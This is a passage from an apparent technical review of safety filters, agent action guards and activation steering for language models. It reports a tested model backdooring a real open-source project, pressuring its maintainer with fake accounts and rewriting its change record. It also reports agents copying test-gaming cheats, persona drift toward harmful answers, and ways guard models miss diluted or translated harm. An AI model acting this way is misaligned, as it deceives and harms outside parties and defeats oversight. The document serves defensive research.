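| 256 | 1 | 1.8 | 16 times | 16 |
| 64 | 4 | 7.3 | 65,536 times | 64 |
| 16 | 16 | 29 | 2 × 10^19 times | 256 |
| 1 | 256 | 470 | 10^308 times | 4,096 |

The model generates 4,096 tokens in every row. Smaller blocks allow a much larger shift for the same amount of generation, but they remove the protection that best-of-n gives against a bad scorer. With blocks of 16 tokens, a scorer that gives a high score to each step towards a one-in-a-billion answer could make that answer common. Some protection remains if the unwanted behaviour fits in a single block. If the model produces the behaviour with probability at most q after any possible beginning, best-of-n produces it with probability at most nq in each block.

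The bound for short blocks is probably too high, because with one-token blocks the model constantly draws the same candidate more than once.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) compared blocks of 16 and 64 tokens with whole answers of up to 256 tokens, using Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Every answer was scored for helpfulness and harmlessness, and it won if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the reference model's answer. Blocks of 16 tokens won most often and whole answers least often. On another set of prompts, with answers of up to 128 tokens and blocks as short as 4, blocks of 16 and 32 tokens worked best. Son and colleagues suggest that shorter blocks gave the value function too little to judge.

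Mudgal and colleagues found that smaller blocks generally gave worse results at the same KL divergence. They used an upper bound in place of the true divergence, which probably made small blocks look somewhat worse than they were. Son and colleagues instead let the divergence rise as the blocks got smaller, up to a bound of about 28 nats for their main method. Both results make sense if small blocks shift the model's outputs more but less accurately. Removing an unwanted behaviour rarely needs a large shift, so a developer should start with the largest block that is accepted often enough, and go smaller only if whole outputs almost always fail.

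Smaller blocks let users see the first words sooner, because the system can show each block as soon as it has chosen it. But the whole answer takes longer, because the system has to stop and score candidates at every block. In tests by Son and colleagues, standard controlled decoding with 16-token blocks took 3.1 seconds per 100 tokens, while choosing among 16 whole answers took 1.0 second per 100 tokens.

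### When the block is an action

All of these methods assume that the system can throw a block away. It can do this with text that nobody has read, but often not with the actions of an AI agent, which uses software tools to do things like run commands, send emails or issue refunds. Deleting a block from the record doesn't undo a refund, so a check at the end of the task may come too late. For an agent, the natural block is therefore a single action, and the filter has to check it before it takes effect.

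If the filter rejects an action before it is carried out, the agent can resample from the same position. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions per task and each has a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Without a filter, 18% of tasks include at least one harmful action. If the example filter checks every action and the agent resamples the rejected ones, this falls to 1%. But the filter also wrongly rejects at least one harmless action in 87% of tasks, so what happens after a rejection matters a great deal.

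The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) is the strictest. A language model checks each proposed tool call, and if it blocks one, the task ends without a second attempt. An error or timeout in the guard also counts as a block. This strictness makes sense when a single harmful action would be a disaster, but if the guard wrongly blocked 1% of calls, few long tasks would finish. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a less strict system, which checks each call against formal rules. If the rules forbid a call, the system can return feedback so that the agent can correct it, or it can repair the call and prove that the new version complies.

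A filter for actions must also judge different things from a filter for text. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that a general content filter such as Llama-Guard judges a command to delete everything on a computer by the surrounding text, not by the fact that the deletion is irreversible. *StepGuard* (2026) instructs its judge to work out where the idea for an action came from, whether the action serves a legitimate goal, and how it would affect data, money and people.

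The filter's threshold should depend on how much harm a missed bad action could do. A lenient filter is enough for reading a file, because the agent can usually recover from a poor choice. A payment or a public message justifies a strict threshold and several redraws. Backtracking algorithms like VGB cannot help once an action has taken effect, because about half of their moves delete a block, and deleting the block does not undo the action.

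### Harm spread over several blocks

Some harms don't appear in any single block. For example, a model may be allowed to refund an order once but not twice. A filter that is given only the current action misses every harm of this kind, even if it catches every harmful action that is recognisable on its own. *LEANGUARD* explains that whether an action is allowed can depend on earlier actions, on what the user has seen or authorised, and on the state of the company's records.

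The solution is to have the filter act on one block at a time but also read earlier blocks. A filter with access to the order's history can stop the second refund before it happens. Reading the history has limits, though. The guard in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* sees at most 20 earlier steps, so it would miss the early steps of a plan that takes hundreds. And if an agent leaks a customer list ten rows at a time, a filter that recognises the pattern at the fifth message has already let 40 rows out.

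An agent can spread an attack over many actions, as happened in July 2026 when the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted the code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, and the model rewrote the record of its code changes when someone challenged it, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

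The attempt failed, and the institute knows of no real harm. The institute counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 test runs, according to a passage from its technical paper quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. These figures are weak evidence of how well filters work, because the tests were deliberately run with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The security team noticed the problem when it saw unusual data transfers leaving its systems.

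A good check on the submitted code might have caught the attack in a single block. But creating an account, proposing a change and leaving a supportive comment are each routine in software development. A filter would have had to connect them to detect that the comment came from the same agent that wrote the code.

An agent's stated reasons for its actions may not help the filter either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers warn that such justifications could make monitoring harder. A filter that reads the agent's reasoning has more evidence about its intentions,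 but that reasoning can also mislead it.

For some tasks, a developer can avoid the problem by delaying when actions take effect. A coding agent can work on a private copy of a project, and the filter can check all its changes together before any reach the real one. The system can then treat the agent's work as a whole output, which it can reject and redraw. Delaying actions is not an option when the task depends on replies from real people, because the agent has to send the first message before it can get an answer.

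## What happens when use differs from testing?

The calculations so far take p, m and f from tests and assume that they stay the same in use. But users send requests that the test set didn't contain. Some of these make the model produce unwanted outputs more often, which raises p, and some make the filter miss more unwanted outputs, which raises m. Filtering can also raise p if the model can see attempts that the filter rejected.

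### How much each change matters

Suppose a developer tests the example filter (m = 5%, f = 1%) on prompts with a base rate of 1%. In use, the base rate might be 50%, or the miss rate 40%, or both.

| Situation | p | m | Acceptance rate | Unwanted share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 1% | 5% | 0.981 | 0.05% |
| Higher base rate | 50% | 5% | 0.520 | 4.8% |
| Higher miss rate | 1% | 40% | 0.984 | 0.4% |
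| Both | 50% | 40% | 0.695 | 29% |

The odds of an unwanted output after filtering are p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − f). The higher base rate multiplies these odds by 99 and the higher miss rate by 8, so together they multiply the odds by 792. This raises the share of unwanted outputs from one in 2,000 to more than one in four. The two changes may well happen together, since a request unlike anything in the tests is new to both the model and the filter.

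A higher false-block rate matters mainly if the system refuses after the filter rejects an output. If the system resamples instead, an increase in that rate from 1% to 10% raises the odds of releasing a bad output by only a tenth.

### What the acceptance rate reveals

A developer can track the acceptance rate without labelling anything, because the system only has to count the filter's decisions. When the base rate rises to 50%, the acceptance rate falls from 0.98 to 0.52, which is hard to overlook. Solving the formula for a gives the new base rate:

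p = (1 − f − a)/(1 − f − m)

With a = 0.52, this is 0.47/0.94, or 50%. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes its use with language models that judge outputs. In simulations for *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), the estimate was correct on average even when the true rate differed between the labelled data and the new data, as long as the judge's error rates were the same on both. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) makes the same assumption for classifiers in general. For the citation assistant, this assumption means that invented citations can become more frequent but must be of the same kind as before.

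When the miss rate rises, the assumption fails and the acceptance rate is misleading. It rises slightly, from 0.981 to 0.984, because the filter now accepts unwanted outputs that it used to reject. A developer who puts 0.984 into the formula with the old miss rate gets a base rate of about 0.6%. The model appears to have improved, but users are getting eight times as many unwanted outputs. If the base rate rises too, the formula gives a base rate of 31% when the true rate is 50%, and an unwanted share of 2.3% when the true share is 29%.

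A filter that rejects almost nothing may not be working. The example filter should reject at least 1% of any traffic, because it wrongly rejects 1% of acceptable outputs. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an assistant that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic check passed every conversation in a test set of 100, but people who read the same conversations found 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, a language model that scored the assistant noted a suspected bug in 125. These notes did not affect the check, which responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

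To detect a rise in the miss rate, m, the developer has to label outputs from real use, because rerunning the filter on the old test set would give the same result as before. Among 3,000 accepted outputs, the developer should find one or two unwanted ones if m is still 5%, and about 12 if it has risen to 40%. Labeling a sample of rejected outputs also shows why an acceptance rate has fallen. If the share of outputs that are unwanted, p, has risen to 50%, then 99% of rejections are correct. If the false rejection rate, f, has risen to 10% and p is still 1%, then only 9% are correct. A few dozen rejected outputs are enough to tell these two cases apart.

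Averages can also hide a change that affects only one kind of conversation. Suppose p rises to 50% in 1% of the traffic and stays at 1% elsewhere. The overall acceptance rate falls by less than half a percentage point, but the number of unwanted answers that reach users roughly doubles, and nearly all the extra ones go to the same group of users. The acceptance rate is therefore worth tracking separately for each type of request.

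### Conversations that change the base rate

Developers train chat models to act as a helpful assistant, but some conversations draw a model out of that role. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured this in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers first had each model play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. For each character, the model answered 240 questions under five different instructions, which made 1,200 answers. Another language model judged whether each answer expressed the character, and the researchers dropped those that didn't. They averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get one vector (a list of numbers) per character, and did the same for answers that the model gave as its ordinary self. They then subtracted the average over all the characters from the ordinary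 average, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. In all three models, the direction along which the characters differed most was similar to this axis.

Projecting an answer's activations onto this axis measures how assistant-like the model is at that moment. To see what changes this measure, Lu and colleagues had three stronger models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual position when helping with coding and writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

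The content of the user's latest message mattered most, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in their usual role. The models moved away from that role when users made emotional disclosures, asked them to write in a particular voice, or pressed them to reflect on their own nature or describe what they experience.

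Lu and colleagues tested the link to harm in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model took on a character and answered an unrelated question. In the second, it received one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer lay from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. The character also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two characters lie about equally far from the assistant.

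In this experiment, the researchers moved the models by assigning them characters. The evidence that gradual drift does similar harm comes from a few individual conversations. In one, Qwen encouraged a user's growing belief that they had discovered a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

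The base rate of harmful answers can change greatly with the prompt. When Lu and colleagues asked the models harmful questions directly, 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers were harmful. When the prompt also assigned the model a character likely to comply, 65.3% to 88.5% were harmful. At most 0.24% of the answers that pass the example filter would be harmful with the direct questions, compared with 9% to 28% when the prompt also assigns a character.

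Lu and colleagues met this shift by changing the activations. Their method, *activation capping*, sets a minimum for the projection:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's activations at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis (scaled to length one), ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection and τ is its minimum. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the formula leaves h unchanged. The researchers set τ close to the average for ordinary assistant answers, so the formula also adjusts some answers that were never a problem. They applied it at every token, in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

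Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that combined a character with a harmful question. The models' scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence did not fall. When the researchers replayed the worrying conversations with the same user messages, the capped models suggested that users seek support from other people, or responded more cautiously to their theories.

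A 60% reduction still leaves many harmful answers, but it helps a filter a lot. If a model gives harmful answers to 80% of some set of prompts, capping lowers this to 32%. With the example filter, the harmful share of the answers that pass then falls from 17% to 2.3%, and the average number of draws needed to get a passing answer falls from 4.2 to 1.5. This assumes that the filter misses the same fraction of the capped model's harmful answers, which a developer would have to check.

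The result may be somewhat optimistic. Lu and colleagues tried many combinations of layers and minimums and chose the best using the same kinds of measurement they report. They simulated the users, and none of the models was a frontier model or used step-by-step reasoning. Steering can also have different effects on inputs unlike those used to find the direction.

The finding that coding keeps a model in its role may not hold for long sessions. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a real coding session with 1,242 user turns at 12 points and ended each copy with an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model liked best. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. A language model scored how assistant-like each reply was, from 0 to 3. For 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.3 points lower after the real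 session, and the gap was often present at the first point they measured.

These scores show a change of tone, not a higher rate of harmful answers, since a model does no harm by naming Python as its favourite language. Some models also ignored instructions about output format more often, which is a problem when a program reads the output. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model of its role restored the usual tone in nearly all the models tested. This changes only the input, so a developer could try it before steering or training.

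### Inputs on which the filter misses more

The miss rate can rise when texts get longer, when harmful content gets subtler, or when the subject or language changes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of length in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained probes on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes check the user's prompt, not the model's output. The training prompts were short, but some test prompts were very long and consisted mostly of ordinary code.

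Other studies have tested guard models, which are language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short unsafe texts inside harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used plain requests that broke safety rules in 13 language settings, then more realistic versions with a professional or official context.

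| Filter | Change | Miss rate before | Miss rate after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | Short to very long prompts | 13.7% | 99.1% | Kramár and colleagues |
| Probe that weights tokens by relevance | Short to very long prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | Kramár and colleagues |
| Probe that takes the highest average over 10 tokens | Short to very long prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | Kramár and colleagues |
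| WildGuard-7B | About 250 to 32,000 words | 13.6% | 99.9% | Chen and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | About 250 to 32,000 words | 16.3% | 31.1% | Chen and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | Plain to realistic requests | 6% | 28% | Zhao and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Plain to realistic requests | 56% | 96% | Zhao and colleagues |

The simplest probe fails on long prompts because it averages over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes only one part in 9,000 to that average. The probe divides the odds of an attack by about seven on short prompts but doesn't reduce them on long ones.

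The probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred scores 10 tokens at a time and uses the highest score, so the rest of the prompt can't dilute it. However, a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. The preferred probe wrongly flagged only 1.2% of long harmless prompts, but a variant that used the highest scores for single tokens flagged 82% of them. Another solution was to train the relevance-weighted probe on long prompts, which lowered its miss rate on them to 1.3% but made training 22 times as expensive.

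Dilution also explains most of guard models' failures. Across the 15 versions that Chen and colleagues tested, the average miss rate rose from 27% at about 250 words to 77% at about 32,000. When they filled the full length with copies of the unsafe text, so that nothing diluted it, detection fell by only about 18 percentage points. Splitting a long text into chunks and checking each one recovered part of the loss, but every extra check adds another chance of blocking safe text by mistake.

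A developer who watched only the acceptance rate would not have noticed this. For 11 of the 15 versions, false blocks became rarer as the texts got longer, so the filters rejected less of both the safe and the unsafe text. The same happened when Zhao and colleagues tested gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, which wrongly flagged 27% of the safe plain requests and almost none of the safe realistic ones. When it judged answers instead of requests, it missed 56% of the unsafe answers, again with almost no false blocks. Zhao and colleagues chose borderline answers, so these figures are probably worse than they would be for typical user traffic.

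A change of subject affects some filters much more than others. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on requests full of technical terms from finance, medicine and law. One request asks how to conceal "haircuts", which in finance are reductions applied to an asset's value to allow for risk. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful requests a filter catches with the share of its rejections that are correct. ShieldGemma averaged 68.4 across public tests but scored 17.3 on the specialist requests, while WildGuard scored about 84 on both. A good result on general tests therefore doesn't show whether a filter will work well for a bank or a hospital.

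Training on specialist examples improved the guard model that Choi and colleagues built. It scored 93.3 on specialist requests, compared with 85.3 when they left those examples out of its training. They generated the training examples and the test requests in much the same way, so the gain on real requests could be smaller.

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of changing the language by translating conversations and their safety rules from English into ten African languages. After translation, the F1 score of gpt-oss-safeguard-20B fell from 97 to 78, and that of Qwen3Guard fell from 64 to 42. The score of PolyGuard, which was trained on many languages, rose from 58 to 61, so it was more consistent but weaker in English than most of the others. The researchers used machine translation and discarded the worst results, but remaining translation errors may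 account for part of the decline.

People who try to evade a filter can raise its miss rate further. Kramár and colleagues found no probe or language model that reliably withstood such attempts. The miss rate can also rise when a developer switches to a more capable model, as Iyengar found for code.

If the filter's miss rate is higher in use, the first remedy is to train and test a better filter on labelled examples from use. Changing the model can compensate only by lowering p. In the example where m rises from 5% to 40%, p would have to fall from 1% to about 0.13% to bring the unwanted share back to 0.05%.

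### When rejected attempts stay visible

The formulas for resampling assume that every attempt starts from the same input. This is no longer true if a rejected attempt stays in the model's context, or if other agents can read it.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study what happens when agents can see each other's cheating. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An agent that could not finish the task within the rules was supposed to stop and explain why. In most experiments, agents could also open a file with their teammates' code, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

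Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of its agents that worked alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

The experiment most relevant to filtering added an AI reviewer that accepted or rejected each submission. The reviewer accepted only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet when 172 agents then saw those cheats, nearly all of which were marked as rejected, 59 of the agents (34%) cheated too. In a separate experiment, only 4 of 68 agents (6%) cheated when the file was empty. With the example filter, a rise in p from 6% to 34% would increase the unwanted share after filtering from 0.3% to 2.5%.

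The reviewer was much better than the example filter. With the same miss rate on the 59 new cheats, it would probably catch them all. Cheating that spreads this way therefore does limited damage as long as a good filter checks every submission. But each miss becomes more serious, because the file then shows the cheat as accepted, and nearly every agent that reads the file cheats too.

Correcting the record after a cheat had been accepted helped only partly. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents who copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked best before the cheat was accepted. After an honest agent warned the team in a chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was marked as accepted.

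Vaid offers two explanations. The first is that acceptance acts as permission. Supporting this, cheating rose from 4 of 68 lone agents to 30 of 68 when one added sentence told them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Describing a filter to the model can therefore raise p before the filter rejects anything. The second is that the file shows agents a method that passes when every honest attempt fails, which would explain why rejected cheats also spread.

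If the second explanation is right, visible rejections should do less harm on tasks where an honest attempt can succeed. This fits the citation experiments by Rao and colleagues, in which telling models which web addresses were dead helped them find working ones.

The effect also depends on the model. When the file held one accepted cheat, 86% of gpt-4.1 agents cheated, compared with 9% when it held none. For gpt-5.6-terra, the shares were 58% and 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

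Cheating can spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread may depend heavily on the task.

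Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the file would stop the spread, but one experiment suggests that a fresh context helps. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty file. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents who had started with an empty file. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

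The safest design starts each retry from the input as it stood before the rejected attempt and keeps rejected outputs in a log that no agent can read. A developer who wants to give the model feedback can pass on the reason for the rejection without the output. The developer can test whether the feedback helps by comparing base rates with and without it on the same prompts. A lower acceptance rate on second attempts doesn't by itself show that the feedback fails, because second attempts are mostly on harder prompts.

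## What does changing a model's activations achieve, and what does it damage?

Activation steering can reduce how often a model produces unwanted outputs. Resampling doesn't change that rate, so when 95% of a model's outputs are unwanted, the example filter still leaves about half of the answers unwanted.

### Finding a direction

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them, and each passes on a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. Call this list h. The standard way to steer, *contrastive activation addition*, starts from pairs of examples with the same prompt and opposite answers. For the citation assistant, one answer would name a real work and the other an invented one. The developer runs the model on both, records h at the same layer and averages the differences:

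v = average of (h for the acceptable answer − h for the unwanted answer)

While the model writes, the developer then replaces h at that layer with

h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose h had only three numbers, averaging (2, 1, 0) for real citations and (0, 1, 1) for invented ones. Then v is (2, 0, −1), and α = 0.5 adds (1, 0, −0.5) at every token. Many papers define v the other way round, so that it points towards the behaviour, and subtract it.

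The developer has to find the layer and the steering strength, α, by trial. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tried every layer at α = 1 and α = −1, then compared nine neighbouring layers at eight strengths and kept the layer where the behaviour changed most. The best layers were between a third and halfway through three of the four models, and about two thirds of the way through the fourth.

Writing the pairs by hand takes work, so *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) builds them from the model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions. The model's wrong answer becomes the unwanted example, and the correct answer becomes the acceptable one.

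A direction that separates two kinds of text doesn't necessarily control what the model does. Russinovich (2026), in *CounterSteer*, found two directions that cleanly distinguished attacks from harmless text but had no effect on the model's behaviour. A developer can test whether a direction controls a behaviour by steering both ways: one sign of α should make the behaviour rarer and the other should make it more common. The developer can also compare the direction with random ones of the same size. In Raj's experiments, random directions had almost no effect, while the learned directions shifted the probability of the behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average.

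### What happens to the acceptable outputs

A perfect filter leaves the mix of acceptable outputs unchanged. Steering acts before the model produces an output and changes the probabilities of acceptable and unwanted outputs alike. A user who would have received a good answer may receive a slightly worse one, with no rejected output to record the change. Steering also lacks best-of-n's guarantee against new harms, so an output that the reference model almost never writes could become common.

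One way to limit the damage is to steer only when it seems necessary. *Constant steering* adds αv at every token. *Conditional steering* multiplies it by a gate, g(h), which lies between 0 and 1:

h + α × g(h) × v

CAST sets the steering gate to 0 or 1, depending on how closely the activation h matches a chosen direction. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) trains a probe to tell unwanted text from neutral text and uses its probability to set the steering strength for each token, so neutral text stays almost untouched. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to keep models in their assistant role, is also conditional because it acts only when the activation's component along a chosen direction falls below a minimum.

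*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate gate for each number in h, so that a number is changed only if it differs reliably between the two kinds of example and its current value looks more like the unwanted kind. The experiments measured how often two small models continued a prompt with toxic text under each method, using the strength that worked best within fixed limits on damage. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise by at most 5%, and the probability given to correct answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU could fall by at most 3%.

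| Method | Toxic outputs, Gemma-3 4B | Toxic outputs, Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% | 6.42% |
| On/off gate (CAST) | 3.70% | 3.56% |
| Gate scaled by a probe (DSAS) | 3.52% | 4.06% |
| CAST with a gate for each number | 2.14% | 2.12% |
| DSAS with a gate for each number | 0.48% | 2.32% |

In the best result, the method removed 93% of the toxic outputs. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked each method's strength using the same scores that they report. The method was less effective at stopping the models from mentioning topics such as football or babies. Gemma still mentioned them at 53% of its original rate, and Qwen at 59%.

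At these base rates, a filter works as well as changing the activations. The example filter alone would cut Gemma's toxic outputs from 6.52% to 0.35%, with about one extra draw for every 13 requests. It would not alter the acceptable continuations.

### When a gate is a weakness

Gated steering depends on a probe, so an attacker who fools the probe also switches off the steering. Russinovich therefore uses constant steering against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. The method subtracts a direction from the model's activations at every token that a tool returns. It leaves the user's message alone and does not directly edit the activations at tokens the model writes, so a request that involves no tools is unaffected.

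On AgentDojo, attacks on five open models succeeded in 10% to 49% of tests without steering and in 0.6% to 7.9% with it. The steered models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on harmless tasks, but performance fell more when a task required reasoning about the steered text. Steering also reduced the success rate of an attacker that adapted to the defence, from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. The strongest filter that preserved usefulness gave almost no protection against the same attacker.

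Steering worked less well when the attacker changed only a detail of an action the user had requested, such as the account number in a payment. Russinovich found that the model determined these details while writing the action, after it had read the steered text. Steering the model while it wrote the action didn't solve the problem either.

### Steering compared with prompting and training

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents SteerScope, the broadest comparison of methods. It covers 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Four are baselines that don't edit activations; two of these use prompting and two use training.

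For each of 500 concepts, a language model wrote 72 pairs of answers, one expressing the concept and the other not. Each method then had to make the Gemma models express the concept while answering ordinary instructions. The method that trains all the weights was tested on only 20 concepts because of its cost. Another language model scored how clearly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2.

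That score is one of the 15 metrics. Eleven others measure side effects:

- whether the answer is relevant and fluent
- performance on general knowledge, language understanding, maths, truthfulness and following format instructions
- two measures of social bias
- how often the model complies with harmful requests and refuses harmless ones

The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many examples a method needs, and how much the choice of examples matters. The researchers calculated a single figure for damage by averaging the losses on the eleven side-effect metrics, each as a share of the metric's possible range.

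Any activation method that produced a stronger effect than the better prompting baseline also did more damage. That baseline uses a language model to turn the concept into a short instruction, which goes before the user's request. A-PSR, an activation method that learns a direction and a gate, raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger. Its average damage was 11% of the metrics' ranges on the smaller model and 12% on the larger.

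Methods that learn from feedback on the model's outputs generally did better than those that only average activations. Stronger steering usually did more damage, although weak steering sometimes improved other scores. Reversing the steering direction removed these improvements or turned them into losses, which suggests that the directions overlap with other concepts.

Damage also tended to grow on unfamiliar inputs. The next table shows results on the smaller model for prompts in English and in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. LoRA is a low-compute form of training that adds a small set of adjustable weights. The last column uses a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency.

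| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Share of combined gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Of the 13 methods in this test, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages than in English, and 9 lost more fluency. The concept usually still appeared, so a developer who checked only for the concept would have missed these losses.

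SteerScope mostly tests whether a method can add a concept, so it offers only indirect evidence about suppression. Adding an unrelated concept to an answer tends to pull it off topic whichever method is used, and removing a behaviour does not require adding one. Prompting may also work less well for suppression. For example, an instruction to avoid invented citations helps only to the extent that the model can distinguish them from real ones. The results still support trying a prompt before steering, and measuring damage on more than one test.

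### What else changes

Raj's study steers seven behaviours up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 cases. The behaviours include refusal, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each case, Raj chose the steering strength with the largest effect that kept losses on three general tests within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj then fixed that strength and tested it on new questions.

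The effects on behaviour held up almost perfectly, but the limits on damage often did not. With a damage limit of 1 point, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable strength, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both the behaviour test and the damage test. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Some failures at 1 point may come from the cautious statistical test, which failed any case where the data could not rule out a larger loss.

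Abilities outside the three tests declined more. With the settings chosen for the 3-point budget, accuracy on school maths fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity rose by 6.6%. The maths test had only 64 questions, and most of the individual drops were within the margin of error.

All of these behaviour scores come from questions with two possible answers. Raj also had the models write freely, and another model scored the results from 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy lowered its score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering against refusal lowered its score from 2.62 to 2.25. But steering either against or towards hallucination raised its score from 1.86 to about 2.08. There were only 24 prompts per behaviour, and nobody checked the scores against human judgements. Even so, a developer who wants fewer invented citations should measure p on free text, because a direction that works on two-option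 questions may make the problem worse there.

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested which other behaviours change when one is steered. In each of three models, they steered about 50 of 67 behaviours, those they could reliably control, at five strengths. Another model then scored every output on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4. Steering one behaviour changed, on average, 33% to 50% of the others, or roughly 22 to 33 behaviours. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the whole range of strengths at which the text remained coherent, so a developer who uses part of that range would see a smaller change.

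These results conflict with Ostermann and colleagues, who list specificity, meaning little spillover into other behaviours, among steering's usual strengths. Steering can be specific on the few tests that most papers run and still slightly change dozens of other behaviours.

About 64% of the variation followed one pattern, in which steering made answers either longer and more elaborate, or shorter. The effects were often lopsided. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

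Developers sometimes try to predict side effects from the angle between two directions. The angle is the same whichever direction is steered, so it can't show when steering one behaviour affects another more than the reverse. It explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and a smaller angle to the refusal direction did not predict a larger effect on refusal. Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a change at one layer affects a later layer, where probes measure the other behaviours. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, this method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. The method needs only unsteered text, so developers can use it to decide what to test first.

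Steering can do the most damage where it has the strongest effect. Cui and Chen found that it improved scores by 10.1% on bias tasks, 5.2% on moral judgements and 34.8% on a pair of tasks covering sycophancy and truthfulness. Steering for most tasks barely changed MMLU scores, but steering for sycophancy and truthfulness tasks lowered them substantially.

### Steering during training

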